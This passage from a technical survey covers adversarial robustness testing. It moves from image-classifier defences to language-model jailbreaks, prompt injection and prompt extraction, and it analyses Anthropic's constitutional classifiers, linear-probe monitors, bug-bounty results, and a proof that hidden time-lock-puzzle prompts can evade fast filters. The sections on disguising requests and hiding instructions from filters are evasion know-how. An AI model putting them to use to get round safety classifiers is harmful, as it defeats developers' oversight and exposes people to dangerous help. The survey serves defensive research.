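|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Both final attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

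The released version therefore has a robust accuracy of at most about 11 percent on CIFAR-10, a quarter of what Madry's network achieved in 2018. Because the test used only 100 images, sampling error could move that figure by about six points either way, too little to change the conclusion. The larger, adversarially trained versions remain untested. The cat-like pictures are poor evidence, because a network can have interpretable gradients without being robust.

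The testers also made a serious mistake. Their first program ran several attack stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some changes were ten times too large. Fort found the error, and the team withdrew its first figures. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attack's altered images to disk and using a separate program to check their distance from the originals and run them through the unmodified defence.

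### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, which works only if the attacks suit the model. It therefore admits only models that

- have gradients that are not zero almost everywhere,
- use no random numbers when they classify an image, and
- run no optimisation loop for each input.

Each rule guards against one of the sources of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified. The second rule excludes "ensemble everything everywhere", DiffPure and randomised smoothing, and the third excludes many defences that adapt at test time. Testing an excluded defence with a fixed set of attacks could easily overstate its robustness, but the defence is not necessarily weak, as the proofs for randomised smoothing show.

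The rules reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. MeanSparse satisfied them, yet AutoAttack still overestimated the robustness of the leading model that used it by about two points. For such cases, RobustBench also lets outsiders submit results from adaptive attacks.

### Can software do the testing?

*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an AI agent can break published defences without help. Carlini, Rando and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 51 working implementations of image defences. They added 24 from a self-study course, which use many of the same ideas in code written to be easy to read. The agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

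The best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It had to work through four stages, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues recorded how many defences it got through each one:

| Stage | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

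Twenty of the forty failures came before any attack began, because the agent could not get the code to run properly. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the TensorFlow library. The later failures came during the attack itself. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent often followed them anyway and never found a remedy. Showing it the published attack on the same defence helped little.

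The same model broke 13 of the 24 course exercises. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 but did worse on real code, so success on tidy exercises is a poor guide to success on research code. The highest possible score may also be below 51. Madry's network keeps 44.0 percent accuracy under attack, just over half of its original 87.1 percent, so even a perfect attacker might fail to "break" a defence of that kind. Coding agents have improved greatly since these tests, so 11 out of 51 is weak evidence of what a current one could do. An agent costs between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even an unreliable one is worth trying before hiring an expert.

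*Auto-ART* is a tool that checks for masked gradients before running a full set of attacks. The paper reports that it detects 92 percent of known cases, but there were only 12, and its author chose the threshold for the main signal to reach that rate on the same 12. The main signal flags large gradients, so it would miss a network whose gradients are close to zero, and the tool would then have to rely on two other signals. A separate score ranks models by how well they separate clean images of different classes. On ten models from RobustBench, this ranking largely matched AutoAttack's and took a thirtieth of the time. But all ten were adversarially trained, and an entirely new defence might separate clean images well without resisting any attack.

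### How much depends on the tester

Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they examined, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If they are right, robust accuracy depends on the tester's skill as well as on the defence, and two defences with the same score may have been tested by people of very different skill. That makes the score awkward to use for ranking defences, regulating them or deciding which to buy.

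Part of the variation is avoidable. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame many unreliable results on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs different implementations of gradient attacks under identical conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. This lets a tester start with code that works, but someone still has to notice which part of a defence to remove, as with CrossMax.

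The skill required may also have become less rare. Athalye and colleagues had to invent techniques in 2018, whereas Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 and Zhang and colleagues in 2024 used only known ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the work as applying those techniques rigorously until the defence breaks or the tester runs out of ideas. Their report combines the work of two teams that began separately, and the two final attacks came within three points of each other on both collections. This single case is weak evidence that thorough testers can arrive at similar answers.

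The tester's skill also matters much more when a defence survives an attack than when it is broken. Anyone can confirm a successful attack, whoever made it, by measuring how much the images were altered and running them through the model. How much a failed attack counts in the defence's favour depends on the testers, so a buyer should ask who they were, how long they worked, whether they had the full code, and whether they stood to gain from succeeding.

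## Applying the three tasks to language models

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters stay fixed while people use it, so the same three tasks arise. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that these tasks are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers.

The adversary may have one of several aims. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give help that its developer has prohibited, such as instructions for making a weapon. In prompt injection, the adversary hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Prompt extraction gets the model to reveal confidential text from its instructions.

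### What changes when the output is text

Suppose an adversary wants an answer to a forbidden question $q$. The search for a jailbreak $p$ is then

$$\max_{p}\ \Pr_{r\sim f(p)}\big[J(q,r)=1\big],$$

where $r$ is a reply drawn from the model $f$, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 if the reply gives a harmful answer to $q$. There is a probability because the model usually chooses its tokens partly at random.

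The formula has no perturbation budget, so the adversary may submit any text. Researchers limit how much an attack may change an image because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label, whereas instructions for a weapon are unacceptable whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues point out that it is still unclear which attacks should count. For example, a model might repeat a harmful passage that the user has just typed, which gives the user no new information.

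The search is also harder. Text is discrete, like the bytes of a program, so a gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token. The judge has no useful gradient either, so researchers optimise a substitute objective that is only loosely related to harm. Automated attacks are better than people at finding the worst input for an image classifier, but Rando and colleagues report that people are better at finding it for a language model. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image classifiers.

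The judge is usually another language model, and its errors can hide a defence's failures. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful replies and the judge recognises 90 of them. If a filter works much like the judge, it may block the same 90 and miss the same 10. The measured attack success is then zero, although 10 harmful replies got through. Human judges make mistakes too, because someone without expertise can't tell whether a set of technical instructions would work.

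Usefulness is just as hard to measure, because no single test set covers everything people ask of a language model. Many of the most widely used models also run on company servers and change without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a result.

Much of the method for image classifiers also applies to language models. A threat model can list the forbidden questions, the adversary's access and the number of attempts. The adversary still moves last, and a filter's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate at the same threshold. Certificates and Tramèr's conversion of detectors into classifiers do not carry over to unrestricted text, because both need a measure of distance. They could apply to images, which some language models accept.

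### Training the model to refuse

Adversarial training needs a known set of changes to search for the worst one. For images, this set can be every change within a budget. For a harmful request, it includes every rewording that keeps the request harmful. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that nobody can search all of these rewordings in advance. Developers therefore train the model to refuse the attacks they know about, and attackers look for new ones.

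Another approach attacks the model's internal activations during training instead of its prompts. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a middle layer and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. A designer can then minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\ \text{refusal}\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\ \text{helpful reply}\big)\Big].$$

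Activations vary continuously, so PGD works again and the budget has an exact meaning. But many changes within the budget may not correspond to any prompt anyone could type, and an unfamiliar prompt may shift the activations by more than $\varepsilon$. The second term is necessary because a model that refused every request would minimise the first. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on refusing attacks, but the model may then refuse more harmless requests.

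Rando and colleagues note that neither approach gives formally quantifiable security, and that the original tests of some language model defences overestimated their robustness.

Training a model to refuse may do little against skilled attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested models on a tenth of the prompts from an earlier test in which people had tried to break a guarded model. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16 percent of them, and one trained for harmlessness to about 14 percent. The 16 percent figure is low because participants had often changed the question's meaning to get past the filters. The model trained for harmlessness failed on 86 percent of a separate set of automatically generated attacks.

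Adversarial training in its original form can still be used on language models that also read pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared such models on 200 photographs. A model without adversarial training identified the object in 69.5 percent of the clean pictures and 38.0 percent of the attacked ones, while a model that had seen attacked images throughout its training scored 62.0 percent on both. However, the attacks were developed on surrogate models, so an attack aimed directly at either model would probably do more damage.

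### Classifiers that read the prompt and the reply

Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their defence leaves the main model unchanged and adds two smaller decisions about whether to accept the prompt and whether to let the reply continue.

1. The designers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
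2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category.
3. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and an automated attacker adds more.
4. The designers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, along with a large pool of harmless text.

The output classifier estimates after each token whether the finished reply will be harmful, and the reply stops if the score passes a threshold. Checking during generation lets users read replies as the model writes them.

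An early version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on nearly all such questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the guarded model answering all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Across all reports, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten.

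The attack in one report seemed to succeed on every question because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the output. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed this error.

This version also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for normal use. Sharma and colleagues then built a second system, with smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7 percent.

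No human testers had targeted the second system. Because the thousands of hours of testing and the low refusal rate come from different systems, they don't show that any one system was both robust and practical.

### A cheaper successor that reads activations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version. The old output classifier read only the reply, but a sentence such as "use twice as much of the second one" can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked. The new exchange classifier reads both the question and the reply. It needs about 50 percent more computation than the two older classifiers together, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to run it less often.

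They put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. A false alarm from this first classifier only sends the conversation to the second, so the user doesn't get a refusal. The first classifier can therefore raise many false alarms, as long as it misses few attacks.

In the final system the first classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the main model has computed anyway. After token $t$, the probe's score is

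$$z_t = w\cdot\psi_t + b,$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers and a positive score indicates harm. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A single odd token can produce a high score, so training uses $\bar z_t$, the average over the last 16 tokens. If 15 of them score $-2$ and one scores 10, the average is $-1.25$ and the probe raises no alarm.

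The training labels cause another difficulty. A harmful conversation often begins innocently, but its label applies to the whole of it. Training on every position equally would teach the probe to distrust harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

With $\tau = 1$ and average scores of $-4$, $-2$ and 3 at three positions, the third position gets over 99 percent of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the probe is therefore barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

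The probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, on about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The final system runs the probe on every conversation, sends about 5.5 percent to the Haiku classifier, and classifies those using a weighted average of both scores.

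Human testers attacked four versions, trying to get each to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
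| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because few high-risk attacks were found. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks, and if attempts were independent, they would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts. This is better evidence of an improvement, but the questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between tests.

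Cunningham and colleagues report a final refusal rate of 0.05 percent, a modest improvement on the 0.073 percent for their own reconstruction of the older design, though they compare it with the 0.38 percent from 2025. A rate of 0.05 percent still means 500 refusals per million requests, and if real attacks are rare, most of the refused requests may have been harmless.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail. They had also found none for the version with two classifiers in sequence. Experts outside the bounty programme later found a jailbreak for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the same could happen to the final system.

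A disguise that gets past a classifier can also make the guarded model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises from successful attacks to a test of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

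### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models accept harmful prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long series of steps to solve.

A small puzzle might ask for the result of starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, and reaches 16 at the tenth step. The puzzle's maker knows that $77 = 7\times 11$ and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings give $2^{1024}$, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use far more squarings and replace 77 with a number hundreds of digits long, which nobody else can factor in practice.

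Harmless prompts vary in their wording, and this variation can carry a hidden message. In the proof, the adversary chooses wording that encodes a puzzle containing a harmful instruction. The model decodes the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

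- Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter must run much faster than the model, and it cannot see the model's internals while in use. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary, and would itself need to be made safe.
- The model must be one that decodes and obeys such puzzles. Ball and colleagues construct it for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

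They also prove versions for slower filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another result covers output filters, including those with more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm in a reply is hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Letting the filter edit prompts does not always help either. Ball and colleagues show that a hidden instruction can survive any edits that a suitable watermark would survive.

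None of this proves that Anthropic's classifiers must fail. Claude was not built to solve hidden puzzles, and the exchange classifier can stop a recognisably harmful reply even if the prompt looked innocent. The probe also reads the model's activations, which the theorem assumes the filter cannot access. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety. Their conclusion is a good reason to distrust a guarantee based only on a fast prompt filter, but an operator can't use it to estimate how many attacks such a filter would miss.

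### Reasoning for longer before answering

Reasoning is the closest counterpart to correcting an image. Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps give them more chances to detect that part of the input is an attack. Gluch and colleagues proved that computing after the input arrives can improve robustness on specially constructed generative tasks. Zaremba and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini.

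In one set of tests, the models solved arithmetic problems and were told to ignore a marked part of the prompt. The adversary filled that part with text meant to produce a particular wrong answer. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero, even though the models had no adversarial training on these tasks. A little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, possibly because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions. With longer reasoning, the success rate of attacks that hid instructions in web pages also fell to zero in most settings.

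Results for harmful requests were mixed. When another language model repeatedly rewrote the request, the attack succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, because the judge may count a reply with general information as a success even when it doesn't break OpenAI's policy. If they are right, the test is weak evidence for or against robustness.

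In another test, forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then also tested each level with the 80 prompts from the other four.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
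| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level doubled the work needed to find an attack but did not prevent attacks. An adversary may also try to make the model reason less, though an operator can watch for unusually short reasoning chains.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, one of the models, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35 percent of injected instructions to ignoring about 75 percent, and from resisting about 60 percent of extraction attempts to resisting about 80 percent. Robustness to harmful requests barely changed.

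These results are based only on the final answer, but some services also show users the reasoning. If each token independently has a small probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, a chain of $L$ tokens does so with probability $1-(1-p)^L$. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, this probability is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, one model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as the limit rose.

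They caution that this drop may not matter in practice, because someone who injects an instruction usually wants to change the final output. The danger is greater if the chain contains a secret or a harmful explanation, since the adversary can read it. Hiding the chain helps only partly, because some models call external tools while they reason. In a simulation of such tool use, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100 to about 87 percent with longer reasoning.

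McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, because a model that misreads an attacked input cannot apply its instructions to it. They attacked images with PGD while repeating an instruction to trust the accompanying text over the image. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for an ordinary model, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust one. With a budget of 16/255, the average for a moderately robust model also rose, from 18.8 to 27.2. An attack that needs more steps takes more computation, but it may still succeed.

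On the 200 attacked photographs, step-by-step reasoning raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 38.0 to 44.5 percent and the most robust model's from 62.0 to 73.0 percent. McDonald and colleagues found only the second gain statistically significant, but with so few pictures, the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points, which fits the hypothesis better. All of these attacks altered pictures, so it is still unknown whether training a model on adversarial prompts would make longer reasoning more effective against jailbreaks.
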